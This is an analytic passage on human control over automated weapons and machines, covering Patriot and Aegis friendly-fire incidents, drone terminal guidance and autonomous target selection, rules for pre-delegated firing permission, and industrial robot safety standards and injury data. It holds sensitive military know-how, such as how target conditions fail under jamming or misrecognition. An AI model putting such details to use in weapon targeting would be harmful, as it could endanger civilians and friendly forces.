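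Even a sceptical crew had few ways to intervene. Hawley considers this the major problem with automatic mode, which he describes as mostly all-or-none, with few "decision leverage points" where operators can influence the engagement. Crews could stop the process but do little to correct one doubtful step and let the rest continue. He concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. He also doubts that better training would fully solve the problem, because people are poor at supervising a machine that rarely requires them to act.

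Drivers sitting at the wheel have the same problem. Kahn and colleagues report that in the first fatal US crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, the driver had been watching a film and had ignored several alerts. Tesla's president had tested the system shortly before the crash and admitted missing motorway exits because he was busy with emails and calls. US safety regulators later found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver apparently played a role.

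### The USS Gettysburg

The Gettysburg had a larger crew and more sensors than a Patriot van. The ship was responsible for air defence for the carrier Harry S. Truman's strike group, which was fighting the Houthis, an Iran-backed movement in Yemen. Its captain and his watch team worked in the combat information centre, where sailors follow the air battle on displays. Aegis, the ship's combat system, gathers the tracks and controls the weapons.

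The crew relied heavily on two systems to tell friends from enemies, and both had been failing for weeks. Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) sends a coded radio signal to an aircraft, and a friendly aircraft's equipment answers with the right code. Link 16 is a data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions. The ship had also spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with the strike group, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, and its crew had no part in planning that day's attack on Yemen.

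Air Force Times reconstructs the evening of 21 December 2024 from the Navy's 152-page investigation, which uses Greenwich time. The carrier's jets set off at around 5 p.m. Link 16 failed at about 6 and came back just after 9. The Houthis struck back sooner than expected with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles, and commanders reassigned some of the returning jets to defend the ships. The reassignment surprised the Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, who called his superiors with concerns.

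The crew's view of the airspace then got worse. To land a helicopter, the crew of the Gettysburg had to reduce the ship's radar coverage until shortly before the missile launches. A radar plane overhead was having trouble with its radar. The Washington Times (2025) adds that the watch in the combat information centre changed while the jets were returning, and the new operators did not know the IFF was faulty. People on the ship believed all the friendly aircraft had already landed. Two F/A-18s on their way to the carrier therefore appeared as "unknown", and the crew took them for cruise missiles.

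Between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. the Gettysburg fired two missiles. The crew of the first jet watched the launch and thought the target was a drone, until the missile turned towards them. They ejected before it hit, and both survived. The second crew accelerated and had their hands ready to eject when the other missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them. The ship had targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire at it.

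At 11:25 the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly markings on a track that others had identified as a cruise missile. A voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, an officer supervising the watch, gave no order to cease fire or break off an engagement for almost five minutes. Others called for a cease-fire, but The War Zone reports that these calls were ignored or unheard. The two launches were about a minute apart at most, so only a very quick response to the first could have stopped the second, and an order after five minutes was too late to help either jet.

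Equipment failures explain why the jets looked unfamiliar, but a person decided to shoot. Investigators found that Hodges had "low situational awareness" and that his team "was unable to help him regain it". They judged his decision wrong given the information he had, but acknowledged that earlier decisions, some beyond his control, had limited his options. The Navy removed him from command about a month later.

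The crew made the decision to fire, and the accounts of the investigation do not describe Aegis firing on its own. The crew had a false picture of the situation, partly because they did not know which of their instruments had failed. The many people in the room could have corrected one another, but most of them were looking at the same faulty tracks.

The Navy's public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), cites insufficient joint training, weak cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup", the duty of subordinates to challenge a mistake. By leaving out the faulty equipment, it makes the incident look more like a pure failure of teamwork than it was. A senior officer told reporters that the IFF fault affected other ships too, and the Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis.

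### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

On 2 March 2026, local time, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the shootdowns to "Kuwaiti air defenses", which could mean a missile battery on the ground or a fighter.

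The Wall Street Journal then reported that the pilot of a Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired three missiles at the jets, according to The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026). In June, Ynet reported that CBS News had also attributed the shootdown to Kuwait's air force. Air Data News notes that neither CENTCOM nor Kuwait had confirmed which weapon was used or what launched it. Neither has published the findings of an inquiry.

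If press reports are right, the person who fired was aboard the aircraft that carried the missiles. Both types of aircraft have IFF, and The Aviationist points out that Western procedures normally call for a pilot to identify a target by eye if other methods fail. Nobody has explained publicly why those checks did not prevent the attack. Without that explanation, the case is not evidence about automation, and counting it as another Patriot failure would be a mistake.

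The same caution applies to an American F-16 that went down in the Middle East on 4 December 2026 after another US aircraft fired on it. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reports that the pilot survived and that an investigation is under way. The Pentagon has replaced the term "friendly fire" with "Incorrect Targeting".

### How the Army and Navy use similar automation

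Patriot and Aegis can both identify tracks, recommend targets, and fire without human input while a person watches. Aegis fires this way under rules that its crew activates beforehand. Kahn and colleagues argue that the services that operate them built opposite habits around this technology. Their comparison appeared in November 2024, a month before the Gettysburg fired on friendly jets.

| | Army with Patriot | Navy with Aegis |
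|---|---|---|
| Preferred control | Guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default | Doctrine favoured human decisions |
| Identifying a track | Two soldiers in a van, linked to a battalion command post | Several qualified officers and sailors |
| Attitude to faults | Crews learned to trust the system | A 1991 training manual warned that IFF might malfunction |
| Aircraft shot down by mistake | Tornado and F/A-18, 2003 | Iran Air Flight 655, 1988, and F/A-18, 2024 |

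The Navy's approach did not prevent the cruiser USS Vincennes from shooting down an Iranian airliner in July 1988, killing nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian boats at the time, reported a military aircraft descending towards them. Unlike the Patriot crews, they would have done better to rely on their system.

Kahn and colleagues cite the 1991 manual as evidence that the Navy taught its sailors to be sceptical. The manual does warn sailors that their IFF may be faulty and tells them to send aircraft to look at an unidentified contact. But it then says that if time is short and no correct reply arrives, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy." Under this rule, if the IFF is broken, a crew with no time to check must treat a friendly aircraft as hostile. It is not known whether the Gettysburg's crew learned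 the same rule, but they made the same kind of mistake.

These records are too thin to show which service's approach is safer. The Houthis tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times after October 2023, and the Gettysburg incident is the only mistaken shootdown in the Navy's account of that campaign. The Navy's apparently much lower error rate can't be compared directly with the Patriot's two in 11, because the Navy figure counts enemy attempts while the Patriot figure counts engagements, and ships and land batteries face different mixtures of targets. The comparison does show that when a human is in charge of the decision, the crew can make a different error by misreading or lacking information that the machine could have supplied.

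### What the crews gained from being there

Sitting at the controls did help the crews. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders could hold back every launcher by ordering it to standby, and no jammer or satellite fault interfered. A remote crew that had lost its link could not have carried out that order.

Being aboard the Gettysburg, however, did not give its crew better evidence that the jets were friendly. The ship could fire its missiles without a data link, but it needed one to know where its own side's jets were. The jets' crews had the best evidence, because they could see the ship and knew they were friendly, but they could only tell the ship by radio.

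A simple calculation suggests why outside evidence matters so much. Suppose that *F* friendly flights and *T* enemy missiles pass a battery, and that the software recognises every missile but mistakes a small fraction *e* of the friendly flights for missiles. Then

share of alarms that are false = *F* × *e* / (*F* × *e* + *T*)

If software detects all ten missiles but mistakes one in 1,000 of 5,000 friendly flights for a missile, it raises ten true alarms and five false ones. It is right about 99.9 percent of friendly flights, yet a third of its alarms would kill a friendly crew if acted on. A check that used separate evidence and caught nine out of ten false alarms would reduce that share to about 5 percent. If the operator looks again at the same track, the share may not fall, because the error is in the track. On the Gettysburg, a list of aircraft still in the air would have been a separate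 check, but the crew did not have a reliable one.

Such checks take time, and sitting beside the launcher does not give a crew more of it. A 20-second call to another headquarters is useless when the crew has ten seconds to decide. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force required its own controllers to authorise every Patriot launch, even in self-defence. This gave the decision to people with a wider view of the airspace, but Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for the rule to be practical. Iraq fired no more missiles for Patriot to intercept, so the crews never found out whether permission would have come in time.

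To give crews more information, the Army later added a fire coordination centre to the battalion command post, because it believed two people in a van could no longer handle the job alone. Hawley observed an operational test of this arrangement and of new software intended to correct the failures of 2003. The test crews had more information and more people to interpret it, but their training was again inadequate, and they still "shot down" friendly aircraft far too often.

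## Decisions made before launch

A Patriot crew may have ten seconds to judge a track, but the people who decide in advance how the battery will respond can take days. Pre-delegated authority moves the human judgement to that earlier stage. When the machine detects a possible target, it only checks whether certain conditions hold.

### How people write permission into a machine

Permission to attack usually takes the form of a list of conditions, and the software attacks only if all of them hold at once.

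| Condition | Example | What the machine needs | How the check can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target type | Armoured vehicles | A camera or radar, and software trained on such vehicles | A tractor looks like a tank |
| Area | A rectangle of 3 by 5 km | Its own position and the target's | Jamming makes the position wrong |
| Time window | 14:00 to 14:30 | A clock | The clock is wrong, which is rare |
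| Confidence threshold | A recognition score of at least 0.9 | The software's own score | The software gives a wrong object a high score |
| Abort condition | A person within 50 m of the target | A sensor that can detect the person | Smoke or a roof hides the person |

The time window is the hardest of these limits for an enemy to defeat, because a clock works without a link, a camera or a satellite signal. The area limit is weaker because it depends on navigation that an enemy can jam.

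Raising the confidence threshold reduces the number of wrong targets the software accepts, but makes it miss more real ones. Suppose an area holds 10 tanks and 200 other vehicles. With a low threshold, the software accepts 9 of the tanks and 5 percent of the other vehicles, so 10 of its 19 targets are wrong. With a high threshold, it accepts 6 tanks and 0.5 percent of the other vehicles, so 1 of its 7 targets is wrong. The planner has to choose a threshold without knowing how many other vehicles will be there. A confidence score of 0.9 does not mean a 90 percent chance of being right, especially over terrain that differs from the terrain in the training pictures.

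### One target, chosen by a human

Terminal guidance is onboard software that steers a weapon through the last part of its flight to a target. It leaves less to the machine than other forms of pre-delegation, because a human has already seen and chosen the particular vehicle or building.

The pilot flies the drone by hand until the target is on the screen, then marks it and confirms. The software stores what that part of the picture looks like, finds it again in each new video frame and turns the drone towards it. The tracking and steering don't need a radio link, so the attack continues if the link fails.

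Russian forces reportedly intercepted the video from one such attack, and Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes it. The drone lost its signal several times early in the recording. At 56 seconds, a message showed that it was waiting for the pilot to confirm a target. By 62 seconds, it had locked on and the message had changed from "Aim" to "Attacking", after which the drone needed no more input.

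According to 24 Канал, the 413th Regiment's analyst told Business Insider that even the Hornet, a strike drone connected through Starlink, may lose its signal during a sharp manoeuvre or steep dive.

*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the distance at which drone software can lock on to a target has grown from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat and two kilometres in the best conditions. A drone flying at 120 kilometres an hour covers those distances in 9, 30 and 60 seconds. A longer range lets the pilot lock on before a jammer near the target becomes too strong, but it also lengthens the period in which nobody may be able to call off the attack.

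One person can authorise several such attacks at once. The software company Auterion says a single operator in a Florida test authorised a strike in which three drones hit three targets. In Defence Industry Europe's *Auterion demonstrates live-fire drone swarm in U.S. test*, Auterion's Lorenz Meier says the goal is to get from decision to impact before the enemy can react. If the company succeeds, the operator will also have less time to react.

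### Hit rates with and without terminal guidance

The most quoted figures come from CSIS, which interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers, and describe the situation around the start of 2025. Autonomous navigation, including the final approach, raised the success rate from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent and cut the number of drones needed per target from eight or nine to one or two. CSIS also says strikes became three to four times more likely to succeed. That fits only a starting rate near 20 percent, since a rise from 10 to 70 percent would be sevenfold. These are an analyst's figures, but some of the people interviewed sell the software.

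Jajcay's team, which flew ordinary FPV drones, hit on 43 percent of sorties, more than twice the best rate CSIS gives for drones without the software. If software had saved the 31 percent that enemy jamming brought down, and those drones had hit as often as the rest, the success rate would have risen to 43 out of 69, or about 62 percent. That would be a large improvement, but much less than fivefold. The improvement could have been larger if the software had also let the team fly missions it declined because of interference.

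Makers' claims are similar to the CSIS figures or a little higher. A Forbes headline that Euromaidan Press links to gives a claimed hit rate of 80 percent but calls human pilots superior. Charter97's *NYT* (2026) describes the Bumblebee as a quadcopter that can continue an attack after losing all contact with its operator. The figure usually given for it is more than 70 percent direct hits, which probably comes from the developer.

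Soldiers who used these systems in 2025 were less impressed. In Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia*, a pilot of the 110th Brigade called AI targeting "raw, unfinished tech" that works poorly when a vehicle is on uneven ground. Heorhii Volkov, who commands a drone unit, found the software most useful when the target was already burning. He said that trees interfered with it and that it could mistake shiny puddles for vehicles.

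Some of the early failures had more to do with training than with the software. Viktor Sakharchuk, whose company makes guidance systems, said that large-scale use began in March 2024 but that interest had collapsed by June, after another firm sold cheap kits without teaching anyone to use them. He had a reason to blame a competitor, but poor set-up would help explain how interviewees could report 80 percent while front-line units saw much less. Differences in targets may explain the rest of the gap, because a parked vehicle in an open field is much easier to follow than a lorry passing behind trees.

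A hit does not show whether the human picked the right target. If a pilot locks on to an ambulance and the drone strikes it, the attack still counts as a success for the guidance software.

By late 2026 the technology was common. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, dates its large-scale use to 2025 on small FPV drones and to 2026 on fixed-wing "middle strike" drones. From spring 2026 the larger drones were attacking Russian supply convoys, which suggests that moving vehicles had become less of a problem for them. The 413th Regiment's analyst said in August that operators still chose the target. Ukraine's defence ministry has also reported technology that automates up to 95 percent of a drone interception after an operator picks the target.

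Many units have nevertheless preferred to keep the pilot connected to the drone. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that fibre-optic drones now make up 70 percent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. Cable had become much more expensive by May 2026, so the Guard presumably had a strong reason to want it.

### Rules for defensive fire

When a ship's crew doesn't know which missiles will come, it can only set rules in advance for whatever arrives. On ships with the Aegis combat system, sailors call these rules doctrine statements. Each one specifies what the system should do with a track that meets certain criteria, such as speed, height, course, distance and its reply to the IFF signal. Responses range from labelling the track to firing at it. The crew can prepare statements for a mission, switch them on when an attack is likely and switch them off when friendly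 aircraft return.

A rule might, for example, permit fire at any track that is within 20 kilometres, flies below 50 metres at more than 200 metres a second, heads for the ship and gives no friendly reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal. A helicopter is too slow to meet these conditions and an airliner is too high. Only its IFF reply would protect a friendly jet flying fast and low, and the Gettysburg's IFF had been failing for weeks before the ship fired on friendly jets.

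Close-in guns leave even less time for judgement. The Phalanx, a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun on many warships, can fire 75 rounds a second at missiles that have passed the ship's other defences. Its effective range is roughly 1.5 kilometres, which a missile flying at 300 metres a second crosses in five seconds. If an operator took three seconds to judge the track and the gun took two to aim and destroy the missile, the missile would already have arrived. The gun therefore has an automatic mode in which it searches for targets, selects them and fires by itself, and the crew's main decision is when to turn that mode on.

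On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, the battleship USS Missouri launched chaff, a cloud of metal strips that reflects radar, to protect itself from an Iraqi missile. A Phalanx gun on the frigate USS Jarrett, in automatic mode, fired at the chaff, and four rounds hit the Missouri, killing nobody. In 1996 a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American aircraft that was towing a practice target for it. Both crew members ejected safely. In each case the gun fired at something its automatic mode allowed it to target, and the people nearby could not stop it in time.

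Such rules leave more to the machine than terminal guidance does, because no human has looked at the particular object. But the rules cover a small space around the ship, and almost nothing civilian flies low towards a warship at 300 metres a second. The crew is also on board and can withdraw the permission when circumstances change. Patriot's automatic mode works the same way but in much busier airspace.

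### An area in which the weapon finds its own target

The broadest form of permission gives a weapon an area to search and a list of target types. The Israeli Harpy, in service since the 1990s, can find and attack radar transmitters whose position nobody knew at launch. A military radar sends out a distinctive signal, so the Harpy's task is easier than telling vehicles apart with a camera.

Some weapons now use cameras to search for targets. Fortune (2022) described the KUB-BLA, a Russian weapon that flies to an area and circles for up to 30 minutes. Some versions carried software to search for particular kinds of target, though an operator still chose whether to attack.

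In September 2026, several outlets reported that a Swedish drone had selected and bombed a target by itself. The test took place in January, at a three-day demonstration that the arms maker BAE Systems Bofors held in Karlskoga. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) says the drone relied on a map a human had drawn. People also set the other limits, and one of them pressed a button to begin. The drone found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive. InternetUA notes that Bofors left the strike out of its press release.

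A pilot stood by throughout the test with a working link to the drone but did not intervene. The drone did not need the link to choose its target, but the pilot remained on the loop and could probably have stopped it. The test therefore provides little evidence about the risk of using the same software where nobody can stop the drone.

The software company behind the test, Scaleout Systems, had published its own account in February. Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) describes five steps:

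1. The drone detects objects and classifies them.
2. It estimates where each one is.
3. It ranks them by type, number of sightings and confidence.
4. If it loses sight of the chosen target, it flies to the last known position.
5. When it recognises the target again with enough confidence, it steers towards it.

Scaleout names a different drone and different targets from the press reports, and describes operating without a network connection, so it may be describing another flight at the same event. Its engineering details are more useful than its account of the setting, which it gives as "deep in the Swedish arctic" although Karlskoga is about 800 kilometres south of the Arctic Circle.

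The drone estimates distance from how large an object looks:

distance = *f* × *L* / *p*

where *f* is the focal length of the camera in pixels, *L* is the object's real length and *p* is its length in the picture, also in pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 12-metre missile launcher that spans 20 pixels is 600 metres away. A 4-metre car that spans 20 pixels is only 200 metres away. Software that took the car for a launcher would place it 400 metres from its true position, and might wrongly conclude that it was inside the permitted area. Scaleout reports final errors of only one or two metres, but those depend on recognising the object correctly. A mistake about the target type can therefore defeat the area limit as well.

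The ranking also lets the drone switch targets without further approval if a more valuable one appears during the flight. The person who launched the drone has approved every object of the listed types within the map as a target, in whatever order the software selects.

It is harder to establish that weapons already choose their own targets in combat. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, reports that Ukrainian investigators found a small Nvidia computer and readable object-recognition software in the wreckage. But the same equipment can be used for terminal guidance, which steers a drone to a target a human has already picked, so the equipment alone does not prove that the drone chose its target.

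### How permission goes stale

A weapon that searches for half an hour acts on facts that a human checked half an hour earlier. Suppose someone has confirmed that an area holds no civilians, and that civilians enter it at an average rate of *r* per minute. The chance that none has entered after *t* minutes is

*P* = e<sup>−*rt*</sup>

The chance *P* that no civilian enters within *t* minutes is e<sup>−*rt*</sup>, where *r* is the average number of entries per minute. The chance of no entry in a very short time Δ*t* is about 1 − *r*Δ*t*, and multiplying those chances over the whole period gives the exponential. If one civilian enters every 20 minutes on average, *r* is 0.05. *P* is then e<sup>−0.025</sup>, or 97.5 percent, after 30 seconds and e<sup>−1.5</sup>, or 22 percent, after 30 minutes.

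| Civilians enter on average | Nobody has entered after 30 seconds | Nobody has entered after 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Once every 2 hours | 99.6% | 78% |
| Once every 20 minutes | 97.5% | 22% |
| Once every 5 minutes | 90% | 0.2% |

A fast FPV drone covers the last kilometre in about 30 seconds, while the KUB-BLA spends 30 minutes over its search area. The same permission is therefore fairly safe for the FPV drone but nearly worthless for the KUB-BLA, except in a very quiet place.

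The formula assumes that the area was empty at the start, that the rate stays constant and that each entry is independent of the others. Families travel together, so *r* should be the rate at which groups enter. The rate can also change, for example when a school lets out at one o'clock, in which case the expected number of entries over the whole period replaces *rt*. The hardest assumption to justify is that anyone knows *r*, particularly where fighting has just begun and people may be fleeing.

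People also leave, which raises the chance that the 20-minute area is empty at the half-hour mark. If visits vary in length and average ten minutes, that chance is about 62 percent rather than 22 percent, but a planner would still be wrong to treat the area as empty.

A planner can turn the formula round to set a time limit. To keep at least a 95 percent chance that nobody has entered, the permission must expire after

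*t* = −ln(0.95) / *r*

which is about one minute when someone enters every 20 minutes, and about six when someone enters every two hours. An onboard camera that spots civilians and aborts the attack could extend this. If it noticed 80 percent of arrivals, only a fifth of the original rate would matter, and the chance of no unnoticed entry in half an hour would rise from 22 to 74 percent. That assumes the camera's misses are independent, when in practice smoke or darkness could make it miss everyone.

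### Withdrawing permission and restoring it

A fixed time limit stays the same whatever happens during the flight. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, proposes a more flexible rule in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point: "Contract immediately, but recover deliberately." Under his rule, a weapon should lose permission as soon as the evidence supporting that permission fails, and regain it only when good evidence has lasted long enough or an independent source has confirmed it.

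A weapon circling inside an approved area might lose its link just as its satellite navigation became unreliable. Unable to confirm that it was still inside the area, it would stop searching for targets. If the software let it resume as soon as it received one good position reading a few seconds later, it could attack on the strength of that reading alone, which the enemy might have faked. Permission to attack could also switch on and off repeatedly as the signal came and went. Engineers prevent similar switching in thermostats by using different temperatures for turning the heating on and off.

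Oktenli would also tie each permission to the evidence that justified it. If the target track or the software version changes before the weapon fires, the permission lapses. While jamming the weapon, testers should plot what it is allowed to do, to find out whether it regains permission too early.

Permission can be withdrawn without a link because the weapon can make the checks on board, but restoring it is harder. Oktenli lists persistent evidence, independent corroboration and fresh operator input as grounds for restoration, and a weapon with no link cannot receive operator input. Its camera and a stored map may together re-establish its position, but they cannot establish that friendly troops have moved into the area or that a ceasefire has begun. Permission that depended on such facts should stay withdrawn until the link returns or the time window closes.

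Persistence is also a limited test because it filters out only brief errors, such as a shadow that looks like a tank in one frame. A puddle may look like a vehicle for 300 frames in a row, and the software would count ten seconds of the same mistake as persistent evidence. A second sensor that works differently, such as a heat camera, would be a better check.

Oktenli answers the objection that an enemy could make an area safe from attack by jamming continuously. The weapon should lose only the permissions whose evidence has failed, so it might still navigate, follow a target or return. It could also still attack some targets if several onboard sensors agreed on them. This is sensible, but brief jamming could still block other attacks. If a weapon needs 30 seconds of clean signal to regain permission to attack, one second of jamming every 20 seconds is enough to stop it, even though the jammer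 is silent 95 percent of the time. Commanders under heavy attack will be tempted to shorten the 30 seconds.

Terminal guidance in Ukraine follows nearly the opposite rule, since the software exists to continue the attack when the link fails. That is easy to defend for a tank 20 seconds away, because the human has just seen the target and little can change in that time. The case for withdrawal is much stronger when the flight is longer or the weapon has more freedom to choose.

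### Careful planning or a late veto

The main argument for setting limits before launch, rather than relying on a last-minute veto, is that planners have more time. A planner can study maps, ask a lawyer and find out when the local market opens, whereas a remote operator may have only seconds to decide, with a poor picture and several other drones to watch. Under the time test, *H* can be hours long during planning, but a veto may fail the test altogether.

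The reply is that planners can only set conditions for situations they have imagined. In Uruzgan, the helicopter crews stopped firing when they noticed brightly coloured clothing. Probably no one would have programmed a weapon to stop when it detected bright clothing, or trained its software to recognise what the clothes implied. The crews needed no such rule because they knew that women in that country wore bright clothes.

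Planning can be hasty, and operators sometimes have time to consider a veto, as when a Reaper crew has a clear picture and a missile still 12 seconds from impact. Another weakness in the argument for planning is therefore that it rests on comparing good planning with a bad veto. A commander can also use both, by limiting a weapon to a small area and a short time window and having it obey an abort command for as long as the link lasts.

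Planning deserves the most trust when the target is fixed and plainly military, few civilians come near it and the delay is short. Lyuba Shipovich, who runs a Ukrainian organisation that promotes military drones, told Euromaidan Press that AI targeting works best against fixed, high-value targets such as radars and air defences, 40 to 120 kilometres away. Planning deserves much less trust when the target is a supply road, because lorries move and civilians use the road too. For a close-in gun with five seconds to act, planning is the only control available, even if it is poor.

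It can also be tempting to remove a human veto where one would have worked. A representative of the Ukrainian manufacturer Frontline Robotics said that autonomy helps drones resist jamming and also lets one operator control more of them. Each drone then gets less of the operator's attention, even when the link is good. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that such battlefield incentives will remove humans from targeting decisions entirely.

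## Industrial robots: local control, remote control and injuries

Factory safety rules are meant to keep a worker's life from depending on a last-second decision to stop a robot. Before anyone comes within reach, the robot must slow down, wait until someone holds a switch, or lose power altogether. The rules also put the worker beside the robot in charge of these measures, even though that worker is the one it could crush.

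### One person can start the robot, but anyone can stop it

A factory robot may accept commands from a panel outside its fence, from a teach pendant (a hand-held control for programming it) and from a computer in an office or another country. If all three worked at once, an engineer in the office could start the robot while a worker was leaning over it.

Under the single-point-of-control rule, once a worker has the robot under pendant control, nobody can start it or end pendant control from anywhere else. The rule was already in the 2011 edition of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots. IDEC, a company that makes robot switches, lists a clause in the 2025 edition titled "Local control, remote control, and single point-of-control".

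The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which covers machinery sold in the EU, has a similar rule. When one control position is in use, the others must not work, except for their stop controls. Only one person can then make the machine move, but anyone within reach of a stop button can halt it. A stop command also has priority over a start command. The regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to EU-OSHA's *Regulation 2023/1230/EU*. Until then, manufacturers follow the 2006 directive that it replaces.

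Under the EU rule alone, an office computer that took control first would shut out the nearby worker's pendant. The worker gets priority from the mode selector, a switch on the pendant or control cabinet for choosing automatic or manual operation. ANSI, the American standards institute, explains that under the 2025 standard the selector should lock in each position, for example with a removable key. A worker who turns it to manual and takes the key keeps control until they turn it back. The standard also allows access codes, which seem weaker because somebody in the office may know the code.

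In manual mode, the pendant's three-position enabling switch stops the arm if the worker lets go or squeezes hard. A speed limit, which the machine-safety company IBF Solutions puts at 250 millimetres a second, gives the worker time to do so. Suppose the arm is half a metre from a worker who needs 0.5 seconds to react, and the arm takes 0.2 seconds to stop. At the reduced speed, the arm would take two seconds to reach the worker, who needs only 0.7 seconds to stop it and so passes the time test. At two metres a second, it would arrive in a quarter of a second, before the worker had reacted. A factory can lengthen the window *W* by slowing the robot, whereas the Patriot crews of 2003 could not slow an incoming missile.

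The emergency stop works in every mode. The button stays engaged once pressed, and releasing it only permits a restart, so the robot stays still until someone gives a separate start command. IBF Solutions lists a default reliability level for the emergency stop that allows up to three dangerous failures per million hours, compared with fewer than one for the enabling switch. The lower reliability makes sense if the button is only a backup to other safeguards, as the European Union regulation requires.

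Lockout gives the strongest protection. The worker turns off the power, locks the switch in the off position with a personal padlock and keeps the key. If several people are working on the robot, each adds a lock, and the power cannot return until every lock is removed, even if a manager orders it by phone. The European Union regulation requires a lockable switch wherever reconnecting the power could endanger someone or the worker cannot see whether the power is still off. For a machine with an ordinary plug, unplugging it is enough if the worker can see that it stays unplugged.

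### Clearing a jam, step by step

Suppose a plastic part has jammed in the gripper of a robot that unloads a moulding machine. The robot is inside a fence with a gate, and an engineer in another city can also send it commands.

| Step | What the worker does | What the rules require | What the distant engineer can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stops the robot from the outside panel | Stop has priority over start, and the motors then lose power | Stop or restart it |
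| 2 | Turns the selector to manual and takes the key | The selector locks in each position | Only stop it |
| 3 | Opens the gate and enters with the pendant | With the gate open, dangerous movement needs a control that someone keeps holding | Only stop it |
| 4 | Holds the enabling switch and moves the arm clear of the mould | The arm moves no faster than 250 mm a second | Only stop it |
| 5 | Goes out, turns off the electricity and compressed air, and locks both switches | Every energy source has a switch, lockable where reconnection is dangerous | Nothing |
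| 6 | Lets out the trapped air and tries to start the robot | Stored energy can drain away safely | Nothing |
| 7 | Goes back in and removes the part | Maintenance is possible with the machine at a standstill | Nothing |
| 8 | Leaves, shuts the gate, removes the locks, selects automatic and starts the robot | A restart puts nobody in danger, and the worker can check that the area is empty or the system blocks the start | Everything, as before |

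The requirements in steps 2 and 4 come from ISO 10218, and the others come from the European Union regulation. The regulation does not mention the attempted start in step 6, but American lockout rules require workers to verify that the power is off. The worker attempts the start from outside the fence, so they are not near the robot if it still has power and moves.

The regulation governs how manufacturers build machines, so it can require a switch that accepts a padlock, but only the employer and the worker can make sure that someone fits one. Step 5 is the easiest to skip, because the arm is already still and the jam may take only ten seconds to clear.

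### Who gets killed

*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) found 41 deaths involving robots over 26 years in a federal census of fatal work injuries. The census has no separate code for robots, so Layne searched its short descriptions for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "laser guided", then read each match to confirm that a robot had played a part.

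In 32 of the 41 deaths, a robot moving under its own power hit or crushed the person. Maintenance was under way in 24 cases, or 59 percent. In 12 of the 17 maintenance cases where the records specify the kind of work, the person was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. Stationary robots were involved in 34 of the deaths. A stationary robot can usually hurt only people who come close to it, and those with the best reason to do so are the people with the authority to stop it.

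The share of deaths that happened during maintenance rose from 42 percent in the first 13 years to 73 percent in the last 13. Some of that rise probably reflects better records, since the descriptions in them became much longer in 2011. The number of deaths stayed fairly steady while factories installed more robots, which suggests that each robot became less dangerous. Layne did not know how many robots the US had or how many hours people spent near them, so his study cannot show how much the risk per robot fell.

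*Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) found 1,076 claims, of which 85 percent involved only medical care or at most seven days off work. Claims fell by 51 percent over the period, but the injury rate across US private industry also roughly halved, so safer robots may not be the reason. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Sener and Chen, 2024) identified 77 robot-related accidents in OSHA's severe injury reports from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of the accidents, which mostly resulted in finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23, which mainly resulted in leg and foot fractures.

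In 1984 NIOSH, the federal institute for workplace safety research, investigated its first robot death. A die-casting operator entered a robot's cell without shutting down the power or locking it out, and was trapped between the back of the robot and a steel safety bar. According to *Novel Robotic Arm Working-Area AI Protection System*, he had 15 years' experience in die-casting and had received a week of robot training three weeks earlier. Despite this experience, he was unprotected because lockout works only when workers use it. A gate that cuts the power when it opens relies less on memory, though a worker can still climb the fence.

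Other victims had no warning that the machine was about to move. Layne describes a worker who died when an accidentally tripped light sensor set a robotic platform in motion. The European Union regulation now requires that, when a machine runs with its guard open, nobody can set off a dangerous movement by touching or blocking a sensor.

Even reaching for a safety control can be dangerous. In one of the Ohio claims, a worker reached under an automated guided vehicle for a safety switch, and the wheel ran over his hand.

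### Driverless mine trucks

Driverless trucks, among the largest industrial robots, haul ore and waste rock at iron mines in Western Australia's Pilbara region. Mining company staff supervise many of them from control rooms in Perth, more than 1,000 kilometres away. People still work near the trucks in other vehicles, and someone has to go out to a truck that breaks down.

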